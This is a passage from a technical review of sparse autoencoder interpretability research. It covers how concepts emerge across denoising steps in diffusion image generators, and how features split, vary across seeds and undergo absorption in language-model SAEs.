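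They could then predict where a dog would appear by finding the strongest features at each location and marking the locations where those features' labels were close enough to "dog". They did this for the nouns in 5,000 new captions. At the first step, when the network's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognizable, the predicted and actual regions had an average overlap of about 0.26 in the narrowest block. If two regions of equal size have this overlap, 41 per cent of each lies inside the other.

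The score of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline, because predicting that a dog fills the whole picture would score the same if the dog covered 26 per cent of it. The improvement over time is more informative. Accuracy rose until the middle of the run and then leveled off, so the layout was mostly settled by then.

In one example, the predicted region for a church covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the final step. More specific features probably covered those areas instead. A part-whole hierarchy could produce this pattern, but so could features that are too blurry at first to separate a door from a wall.

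### Moving objects and changing styles

To test control over layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a bee or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. They added the object's features inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature across the whole picture, for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting. They counted a style edit as a success if it moved the picture closer to the concept, as measured by CLIP. They used LPIPS to measure how much the style edits changed the picture.

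| Stage of the run | Object in the chosen quarter, per cent | Successful style edits, per cent | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23 | 78 | 0.114 |

Object edits would succeed 25 per cent of the time by chance, so only the early ones clearly worked. The style results are closer together than they look, because any increase in similarity counts as a success and a random change might increase it half the time. The average increase separates the stages better, at 0.021 in the middle of the run and 0.007 or less at either end.

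The researchers' settings for moving objects list an edit strength of 4,000 early in the run, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The early edits may therefore have worked better partly because they were ten times stronger than the middle ones. But stronger edits later in the run might just have ruined the picture, as the middle edits already caused visible distortions.

Tinaz and colleagues conclude that composition comes first and that "more abstract and high-level concepts", such as artistic style, emerge later, but Kong and colleagues put abstract concepts at the start. Both groups see large regions first and small ones later, though a large region isn't necessarily an abstract concept. A book's position is a concrete fact about one picture, whereas "cartoon" applies to many pictures with different layouts.

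Features that seem to represent style also appear at all three stages, including the first, where steering them rearranges the picture without giving it the style. So a feature can be active well before it is useful for control. Other features are active only at certain corners or edges of the picture, whatever it shows. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these result from the fixed $K$, which makes the SAE use $K$ features even when there aren't enough meaningful ones.

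### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

None of this tracks a single feature across the denoising steps, because each SAE has its own dictionary. The features in two dictionaries may not match one-to-one, even after reordering. One dictionary could divide a set of animal pictures into cats and dogs, while another divides the same pictures into fur, snouts and tails. Comparing the features' directions isn't enough either, because the network may encode the same concept differently when there is less noise.

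Tinaz and colleagues matched features by their labels. For each of the three styles, they took a feature from the middle dictionary and looked in each of the other two for the feature with the most similar word vector. This finds features with similar labels, but two features labeled "painting" might respond to different things. The cartoon feature has the number 1722 in all three dictionaries, perhaps because the SAEs started from the same initial weights. The matches for the other two styles have different numbers at each stage.

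### One feature for a whole run

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* avoids the matching problem with ReSAE. ReSAE joins the activations of one image location at six timesteps into one vector and trains one SAE on these vectors. Each feature then has a direction at every timestep, so it has its own time course.

Training directly on the joined activations works poorly, because most of each activation carries over from the one before. ReSAE therefore fits a linear prediction of each activation from its predecessor and keeps only the error:

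$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Suppose one number in the activation takes the values 0, 0, 4, 2, 1, ½ over the six timesteps, and the fitted prediction is half the previous value. The errors are then 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. The original sequence is nonzero at four timesteps, but the error is nonzero only at the third, when something new entered, because the fading afterward was predictable. An SAE trained on the errors can represent this change with a feature tied to the third timestep. Running the prediction forward from the errors recovers the full sequence.

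In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64 per cent of ReSAE's features made at least three fifths of their change in a single transition between timesteps, compared with 4 per cent for an SAE trained on the joined activations. Much of this gap comes from measuring change with the linear prediction that ReSAE uses in training. With plain differences between timesteps, the figures are 59 and 37 per cent.

The main test switched the prompt partway through a run, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four possible steps. A classifier then tried to identify the step from the difference between the switched run and the original. The researchers gave it either all the units of a representation or only the five most informative:

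| Representation | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, five units |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One SAE on the joined activations | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Separate SAEs on the prediction errors | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Dense prediction errors | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Chance is 0.25. The last row gives the dense baseline, which most work on SAEs in image generators lacks. ReSAE did worse than the dense activations when the classifier could use all units and about the same when it could use only five. Separate SAEs beat both because each of their features belongs to one timestep, but they bring back the matching problem. On a diffusion transformer, a newer type of generator, ReSAE scored 0.80 and the dense activations 0.68, with chance at one third.

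ReSAE can also identify the step at which something changed without using a classifier. The time courses of the five features that changed most gave the right step in 60 per cent of cases. Five features were much less useful for identifying the kind of edit, with a score of 0.513, where guessing would score 0.5. ReSAE also doesn't supply a hierarchy, because most features act at only one transition. A coarse early concept and its later details would usually be separate features, and someone would still have to link them.

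### One dictionary for all blocks and steps

*SharedSAE* uses one dictionary of 10,240 features for four blocks of the image generator SDXL 1.0 at all 50 steps, with $K = 20$. Surkov and colleagues studied the same four block positions in SDXL Turbo. A small adapter for each block converts that block's activations to a common form. The encoder also shifts each feature's strength by an amount that depends on the timestep and block.

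SharedSAE's dictionary left 40.0 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 49.2 per cent for four separate SAEs, and used about a quarter as many parameters. The comparison somewhat favors SharedSAE, because the separate SAEs came from work on single-step generation and the researchers ran them in that setting.

With a shared dictionary, one can check whether the same features stay active. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between a concept's five strongest features and its five strongest at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run. The other blocks showed the same trend. Activity also shifted from the earliest block toward later ones. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, for example, a feature in the earliest block faded while one in the last block rose.

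This links the order in time to the order across blocks, since Surkov and colleagues associated the earliest block with composition and the last with color and texture. But the timestep offset makes the order in time harder to interpret, because a feature can fade when its offset falls, even if the activation stays the same. Two features that respond to trains, one early and one late, might also be successive versions of the same concept instead of a parent and child.

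Feature 6223 is a better candidate for a parent. It ranks among the strongest features for cats, dogs and horses, is 10 to 100 times weaker for other concepts, and follows the animal's body across species and poses. It looks like the top of an is-a hierarchy, with "four-legged animal" above the individual species. This evidence comes from comparing concepts, not from the order of the denoising steps.

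### Diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion's network shrinks the grid and then enlarges it, so its blocks work at different scales. Diffusion transformers instead use a stack of similar blocks. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations.

The method finds features from a written request. For each feature, it takes the 64 image patches that activate the feature most and averages their embeddings from a model that places images and text in the same space. It can then find the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of "red dress". Searching with the difference between the embeddings of "red dress" and "dress" works better, because it favors features for the color over features for the garment.

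In 1,000 editing tasks, steering the single retrieved feature achieved up to 86 per cent of the improvement that a dense direction gave in how well the edited region matched the request. The dense direction had an advantage because it was computed from a second picture that already showed the desired result. The researchers also chose the best-scoring strength for each edit, so ordinary use would probably give weaker results.

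D-Scope's SAEs came from models that generate a picture in one step, so the paper can't show how concepts change across steps. But it also tested SAEs from one of these models in the slower model it was derived from, applying the same direction at every step. The best SAE again reached 86 per cent of the dense improvement. This suggests that some directions keep their meaning throughout a run, which would be surprising if every stage used its own set of concepts.

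D-Scope also warns about reconstruction scores. One SAE explained 99.97 per cent of the variation in its activations while using only 1.5 per cent of its features. Even with such accurate reconstruction, a graph drawn from such a dictionary would miss most concepts.

### Noise hides fine detail first

The coarse-to-fine order may have little to do with SAEs or even with the network. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, trace it to the way noise affects pictures. Any picture is a sum of slow variations, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and fast ones, such as the edges of leaves. The slow variations are far stronger, but the usual noise is equally strong at every scale. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal that remains at timestep $t$ and $C_i$ is the natural variance at scale $i$, the ratio of signal to noise is

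$$\text{SNR}_i(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\, C_i}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Take a layout component with variance 100 and a detail with variance 1:

| Remaining signal, $\bar\alpha_t$ | Ratio for layout | Ratio for detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the middle row, the layout is 11 times as strong as the noise, and the noise is 9 times as strong as the detail. A network given this picture can estimate the layout, but the noise obscures the detail. Its activations will therefore be more informative about layout than about detail, whether someone reads them through an SAE, a probe or single neurons.

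Falck and colleagues then changed the noise so that every scale disappears at the same rate. A model trained this way generates coarse and fine structure together and does about as well on standard image benchmarks. So the usual order comes from the choice of noise, and a good image generator doesn't need it. Training SAEs on such a model would be informative. If its early features covered small details as often as whole objects, the levels found in Stable Diffusion would largely reflect the noise.

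Other researchers have detected an image's layout early in denoising without using sparse codes. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) trained probes on dense activations, and the probes could outline the main object by the second denoising step. By the fifth step, the activations showed the layout of a hotel room, while a standard depth-estimation program failed on the partly denoised picture until the eleventh. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses dense activations from a fifth of the way through a run because they already show the objects' layout.

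The starting noise partly determines the layout before the first denoising step. Ban and Wang (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, trained a detector to find patches in the starting noise that tend to produce objects. Copying a patch into different noise made an object appear at the new location. SAE features that predict the layout at the first step may partly be detecting such patches.

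*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers across layers rather than timesteps, training both on the same activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5. On pictures of cat and dog breeds, both methods identified the same layer as the most fine-grained. The SAE made it easier to see what that layer encoded, but it wasn't needed to order the layers by how fine-grained they were.

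### A sudden change of class

"Coarse" can describe levels of content as well as spatial scale. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) examines these levels. The researchers added noise to photographs up to a chosen point, then had an unprompted diffusion model remove it. With a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At about half the full noising time, the subject suddenly became something else.

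Past that point, some details survived in the new subject. The leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights. To measure this, the researchers compared an image classifier's activations for 10,000 original pictures and their new versions. Similarity in the last layer, which represents the class, dropped sharply at the transition. Similarity in the early layers declined smoothly and ended up higher than in the last layer.

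They explain the transition with artificial data whose hierarchy they know exactly. A class expands into two parts, each part into two smaller ones, and so on for ten levels, ending in a row of 1,024 symbols. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand into eight different pairs, so only a quarter of the possible pairs (256 of 1,024) are valid. This helps a denoiser correct errors, because a wrong symbol often forms an invalid pair with its neighbor.

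Let $p$ be the probability that the denoiser assigns to the correct symbol at one level. With these numbers, the approximate probability at the level above is

$$p' = \frac{p^2 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{7}{255}\,(1-p^2)}{p^2 + \tfrac14\,(1-p^2)}.$$

Starting from 0.40 at the bottom, the formula gives 0.45, 0.51 and 0.60 for the next three levels and 0.99 for the class. Starting from 0.20, it gives 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09, then 0.03 for the class, which is the 1 in 32 expected from guessing. The threshold between these outcomes is about 0.29. Slightly more noise can therefore turn near certainty about the class into a guess while making the symbols at the bottom only slightly less certain.

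The calculation describes the best possible denoiser for this data and involves no trained network or SAE. Any generator that approximates this denoiser well should settle different levels at different times, and an SAE trained on that generator should detect the difference. Hierarchical data and noise alone would therefore lead one to expect different levels at different timesteps.

Sclocchi and colleagues dispute the idea that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. In their account, the class becomes certain within a narrow window, while details become certain gradually, some of them before the class. A general concept can therefore become certain after a specific one, which doesn't fit a scheme where each earlier timestep is a more abstract level.

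The timing may not apply to Stable Diffusion, where the prompt usually specifies the class from the start. It also depends on how it is measured. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the transition at 60 to 70 per cent of the noising time, based on CLIP embeddings.

### What would show that sparsity helps

The most direct test would repeat the layout prediction of Tinaz and colleagues with dense activations. The same 40,000 labeled pictures could train a linear map from each dense vector to a word vector, and the same overlap score could compare this map with the SAE at each stage. If the SAE scored higher early on, or separated objects from their parts when the dense map could not, sparsity would have revealed something the dense map missed. If their scores matched at every stage, the SAE would still be a convenient way to label concepts, but the order in which concepts appear would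 be equally visible without it.

None of these studies made that comparison. The dense baselines in the ReSAE and D-Scope work concern the timing of a prompt switch and the strength of an edit. *CASL* also compares edits, and its sparse directions scored 4.47 for precision on smiling faces, against 3.20 for a dense method, but it used supervision to choose those directions.

Another kind of evidence would be a link within individual pictures between an early feature and its later refinements. For example, removing a face feature might weaken an eye feature later in the same run.

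Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, come closest. They replace certain layers of the image generator FLUX.1-schnell with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. For a given prompt, they hold the network's attention pattern fixed so that they can calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. The resulting graph shows which features contributed to a detail of that picture, such as a cat's eyes.

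They tested such links by intervening on the features. When they tried to overcome the model's preference for a certain color, features chosen from the graph worked more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. This suggests that the computed links contain information that is missing from co-occurrence, which is all that Kong and colleagues' table records.

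However, each of these graphs covers a single denoising step. It can connect features in an early layer to features in a later one, but not a face feature at the start of the run to an eye feature near the end. To link features across steps, researchers would have to follow a feature's effect through the partly denoised image that each step passes to the next. None of the studies here has traced such a link.

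## Feature splitting in language models

Researchers first saw something like a hierarchy of text features when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations. If a broad feature in a small dictionary is the parent of the narrow features that replace it in a larger dictionary, then the features in a series of increasingly large dictionaries would form a tree of concepts.

### From one feature to many

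Anthropic described this splitting in its one-layer model, using dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. One example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to be active on every token of such strings. The middle dictionary has three, which together cover about the same tokens, and the largest has many more.

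Of the three base64 features, one responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature exists because the tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token. A token made of digits is therefore never followed by another digit, and the feature gives digits a low score as the next token. The split helps the model make predictions, although it reflects tokens more than concepts.

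Each of the three features covers a kind of base64, which fits an is-a hierarchy. But they divide base64 in two ways, by the characters in a token and by what the string encodes, so a token of letters from a string that encodes text belongs in two branches.

Anthropic saw the same thing on a larger scale when it linked features for technical writing across the three dictionaries. It connected two features if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where at least one was active. Some features split. For example, one that is active on "the" in mathematical prose, and makes words like "denominator" more likely, gained a narrower version for machine learning that favors "dataset" and "classifier". Other features merged, so that one narrow feature was linked to several broad ones, and Anthropic called the overall structure "more complex than a tree".

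In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the features, respectively, were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features.

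San Francisco is their best-known example of a split. According to Peng and colleagues, a smaller dictionary has a broad feature for the city, while the largest has features for particular places, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, close to its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. These places are parts of San Francisco, so the hierarchy is part-whole, unlike in the base64 example.

Two features are "close" here if their directions form a small angle, which is how *Scaling Monosemanticity* defines a feature's neighborhood. A small angle shows that two features are related, but not that one is the parent of the other. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also has more than one possible parent. The dictionary with 1 million features has a feature for tourist attractions, which is active on mentions of the bridge, and another for transit infrastructure, which covers bridges in general.

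### Families within one dictionary

A large dictionary may also contain both broad and narrow features, in which case there is no need to compare dictionaries of different sizes. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looks for groups of such features in text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarize a whole text. It clusters a graph of SAE features into "feature families".

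The overlap between the texts that activate two features can show which feature is the parent. Suppose a food feature is active on 2,000 texts, a potato feature on 100, and both on 95. Then 95 per cent of the potato texts activate the food feature, but only about 5 per cent of the food texts activate the potato feature, so food is the natural parent. The angle between the two features' directions cannot show this, because it is the same whichever feature comes first.

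Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from the activations of an SAE trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini Embedding 2. The SAE has 131,072 features, so this is a little under one pair per feature. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Hash browns are a kind of food, but Coltrane is not a kind of jazz, so the method finds topics that imply other topics, which is a looser relation than "is a kind of".

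The relation may also come from the texts, as with "make" and "making", so it would help to know how many of the pairs remain in a network with random weights.

### New features and recombined ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary only splits a smaller one's features into finer ones or also holds new information. They moved features from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

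If an activation is exactly $u$ and the small SAE already reconstructs it, adding a feature from the larger SAE that also represents $u$ changes the reconstruction to $2u$ and increases the error. If the small SAE had missed $u$, the added feature would reduce the error. The change in error therefore shows whether the feature adds new information or repeats what the small SAE already had.

There are too many combinations of features to test them all. Leask and colleagues found that the angle between directions predicts the result fairly well, so for GPT-2 they counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

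By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary (43 per cent) have no counterpart in the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. When this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. A tree built from these dictionaries would need hundreds of branches at the second level that have no parent at the first.

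The other new features do resemble old ones, and the researchers could swap the old features for the new without counting anything twice. Some of these swaps are ordinary splits. In others, one new feature resembles several old ones, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Let blue and square be perpendicular directions of length 1. Both SAEs can reconstruct a blue square perfectly, but the small one needs two features of strength 1, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$, while the larger one needs a single feature of strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore pushes an SAE with enough features toward the nine combinations,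 which leaves it with no feature for blue.

Someone comparing these two dictionaries would see "blue" split into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", even though the network stores only colors and shapes. The sparsity penalty creates this lower level of the hierarchy by favoring codes with few active features.

To find out whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from about four parts in a dictionary of 2,304. The meta-SAE split the Einstein feature into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Many of the parts resembled features in a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

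The decomposition is informative but far from complete. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts account for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Some parts would also be odd parent concepts. The rugby feature contains sports and references to Ireland, but also words that start with R, and the Android feature contains mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

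This leaves two accounts of splitting. Anthropic had conjectured that the narrowest features are the real ones and that a small dictionary merges similar features into a summary, which would make the broad features at the top of the tree products of the SAE. If Leask and colleagues are right that narrow features are combinations of broader parts, those parts are closer to what the model stores, and the SAE assembled the narrow features at the bottom from them.

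### The same data with a different seed

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes mixes the effect of size with the ordinary variation between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated that variation by training SAEs of the same size on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

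The features in two SAEs have no common order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Separate training runs shared 42 per cent of their features for SAEs with 32,768 features on the small language model Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,072 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Comparing more runs increased the share of features with a match only a little. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

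Features with no match in the other SAE were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, although its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.1. A narrow feature that looks like a child of "legal citations" can therefore appear in one training run but not another.

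ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier work with smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90 per cent agreement. Among TopK SAEs, agreement rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries and larger $K$. So the large dictionaries that show the most splitting also have features that depend most on the seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $K = 64$. For each feature, they measured the share of other runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every other run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent partly because the test ignores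 the encoder, which makes a match easier. The model and dictionary size also differ.

Switching off unstable features damages the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found this even when they switched off four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

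The unstable features occupy nearly the same region of activation space across runs, so they are not just noise. This region has fewer effective dimensions than the one that stable features occupy, and different runs seem to divide it differently.

The triangle of dog, grass and ball shows how this can happen. Its three directions are 120 degrees apart, and both this triangle and a copy turned by 60 degrees can reconstruct any point in the plane with non-negative strengths. Each direction in the first triangle is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbor in the second, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the two dictionaries share no features, although they cover the plane equally well. A parent-child link that ends at a corner of the first triangle has no counterpart in the second.

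### Colors and days of the week

Concepts that lie along curves or surfaces give SAEs this kind of freedom. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B about 900 prompts that each contained a color's hex code, the number that web pages use to specify it. The activations formed a curved surface, with the hues arranged in a circle and lightness as another dimension. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from one color to another, the model's predictions of the color's name also changed gradually, so the model evidently uses the surface.

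An SAE can divide this surface into patches, much as it divides the loop of weekdays, and an SAE with a larger dictionary can divide it into smaller patches. Features for navy and sky blue might then replace a single feature for blue. This split would look like a branch in a tree, even though the surface doesn't branch there.

Most of the SAEs had features for a year's last digit and features for decades. The year 1987 is then a combination of "ends in 7" and "the 1980s". Neither category contains the other, so these features are closer to the colors and shapes described by Leask and colleagues than to a tree.

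To find out how an SAE covers a surface, Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together. They record each feature as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $-1$ if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together after accounting for all the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The couplings are mostly positive when a few features serve as coordinates for the whole surface, and strongly negative when each feature covers its own patch.

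The SAEs for Llama fell between these cases, with many overlapping features for each surface. Couplings still identified the features that belonged to colors, days and temperatures. The angles between feature directions did not, because features for different patches of a surface can point in quite different directions. Neighborhoods like the one around the Golden Gate Bridge rely on angles, so they may miss related features.

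The sign of a coupling separates patches from coordinates, but it can't separate patches from the branches of a tree. With only two features, the coupling is

$$J = \tfrac14 \ln \frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}}\; n_{\text{second only}}},$$

where each $n$ is a number of texts. Suppose features for Monday and Tuesday are each active on 100 of 1,000 texts, and both are active on two. Then $J = \tfrac14 \ln\,(2 \cdot 802 / 98^2) \approx -0.45$. Features for cats and dogs with the same counts have the same coupling, although cats and dogs are separate kinds of animal and Monday and Tuesday are neighbors on a loop.

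A tuning curve, which shows how a feature's strength changes as a concept changes gradually, can distinguish features along a loop or surface from features on separate branches. On a loop or surface, one feature fades as its neighbor grows, and the neighbors come in a fixed order. Features on separate branches would have no such order and would switch abruptly. Bhalla and colleagues found smooth, overlapping curves for features representing calendar years, as expected for a loop or surface.

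Concepts that a model arranges in a loop can still belong to an is-a hierarchy. Tuesday is a day of the week however the model arranges the days, and an SAE might have a general day feature that is active on all seven. But the loop undermines the idea that every narrow feature marks a separate kind of thing. The loop of days has seven natural divisions, whereas the number of narrower features under a general color feature may depend on little more than the size of the dictionary.

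Bhalla and colleagues also found that SAEs that disagree about individual features agree closely about the shape of a given surface.

### When a feature counts as indivisible

Peng and colleagues take the opposite view, that indivisible features exist and SAEs can find them. They call these features atomic and define them by whether a dictionary can do without them. Their theorem about the disadvantage of a smaller dictionary also covers dictionaries of the same size or larger. It applies to a dictionary $A$ if $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, which prevents two different sparse codes from producing the same activation. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary that meets this condition can describe every activation exactly with a smaller $K$. Any that does so with the same size and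 the same $K$ must contain the same features.

So a feature can be indivisible even if its concept has obvious parts. "Einstein" involves science and Germany, but whether the Einstein feature is atomic depends on whether an equally economical dictionary could replace it.

Despite this result, the nine colored shapes can describe each picture with one feature instead of two, but only because blue and square always have the same strength. If the network could also produce an activation with blue at 1 and square at ½, the closest point along the "blue square" direction would have both at ¾. The theorem assumes that strengths vary freely in this way and that every combination of $K$ features occurs. These are strong assumptions for real text, where many combinations of topics never come up.

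The theory predicts that a parent concept lost in a medium-sized dictionary should return in a large one. Suppose the parent is pet and its two children are dog and cat. An SAE with only one feature for these concepts will learn something close to pet. With two features, the best solution is to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature is active for both animals. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

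Peng and colleagues found this pattern in features for the first letters of a text. The table shows how often the broad feature for "a" was active on inputs with each of four longer prefixes:

| Features in the dictionary | "ah", per cent | "ab", per cent | "ap", per cent | "as", per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

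The medium dictionary has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its broad feature misses most of those inputs. The largest dictionary has features for all four prefixes and a broad feature that again responds to those inputs. In two further tests, on places and biological species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features also performed best on average at every level of the hierarchy.

However, the researchers also increased $K$ with dictionary size, from 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 features to 64 for the next three sizes and 128 for the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the larger $K$ as well, the dip disappeared. In this example, the parent vanished mainly because the SAE could use too few features per input.

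This may also explain why the San Francisco features lie so close together. Peng and colleagues suggest that the penalty in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs was too strong, so the feature for each place had to include part of the city's direction. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, the directions of features for prefixes starting with "a" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features, but only 0.008 in the largest. With enough features and a large enough $K$, features for specific concepts no longer need to include the direction of the broader concept they share, and small angles between features no longer indicate that they are related.

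These results all come from embeddings of whole texts, whereas the studies of splitting and seeds used activations inside language models. They are also hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained with different seeds share fewer features when $K$ is larger. Some of the differences between seeds may come from rare features, which an SAE should recover last according to the theory, but that doesn't obviously explain the effect of $K$. Training SAEs with several seeds at each size on a language model's internal activations, and raising $K$ along with the size, would show whether the features converge.

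## Feature absorption, or how sparsity switches off general concepts

Peng and colleagues' broad feature for "a" did not activate on most of the texts starting with "ab". This is an example of feature absorption, which comes from the same preference for few active features that Kong and colleagues credit with revealing hierarchies.

### Why the cheapest code leaves out the parent

Suppose a model represents "dog" with the direction $p$, and what distinguishes a poodle from other dogs with the direction $c$. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and $c$ never appears without $p$. The model's activation is then $p$ for most dogs and $p + c$ for a poodle.

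An SAE with one feature along $p$ and another along $c$ gives a faithful code. For a poodle, both features are active at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. But the SAE could point its second feature along the sum instead:

$$q = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt2}, \qquad p + c = \sqrt2\, q.$$

A single feature at strength 1.41 now rebuilds the poodle exactly.

| Picture | Faithful code | Code after absorption |
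|---|---|---|
| Another dog | dog 1 | dog 1 |
| Poodle | dog 1, poodle 1 | dog 0, poodle 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct every picture perfectly, but the one on the right has a smaller penalty, so training favors it. The dictionary still contains a feature that anyone looking at the pictures that activate it would conclude means "dog", but that feature does not activate on pictures of poodles.

The numbers are the same as in Leask and colleagues' blue square example, but because a poodle is always a dog, absorption can happen even when the SAE has no extra features.

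TopK has no penalty on activation strengths, but absorption still lowers the reconstruction error by freeing one of the $K$ places for something else in the picture.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that training can reach this code gradually. Let the poodle feature point along $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The dog feature then needs only strength $1 - \delta$ on a poodle. If all directions have length 1, the two strengths add up to

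$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = \tfrac12$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so every small step toward absorption lowers the loss.

They also trained an SAE with four features on activations built from four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept (the child) could appear only with another (the parent), the parent's feature did not activate on inputs containing both. *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, a write-up of the same experiments, gives the strength of the child's feature on these inputs as 1.42, almost exactly $\sqrt2$.

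Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another run, the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time. When both concepts were present, the parent feature was still active at 0.61 under a weak penalty, but inactive under one four times as large. With the larger penalty, the merged feature responded to the child alone at strength 0.70. If that feature pointed along $p + c$, it represented a child without a parent as half parent and half child.

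Full absorption depends on the parent and child keeping a fixed ratio of strengths. When the parent's strength varied, its feature often stayed weakly active to correct the difference, which is a soft form of absorption.

### Several children at once

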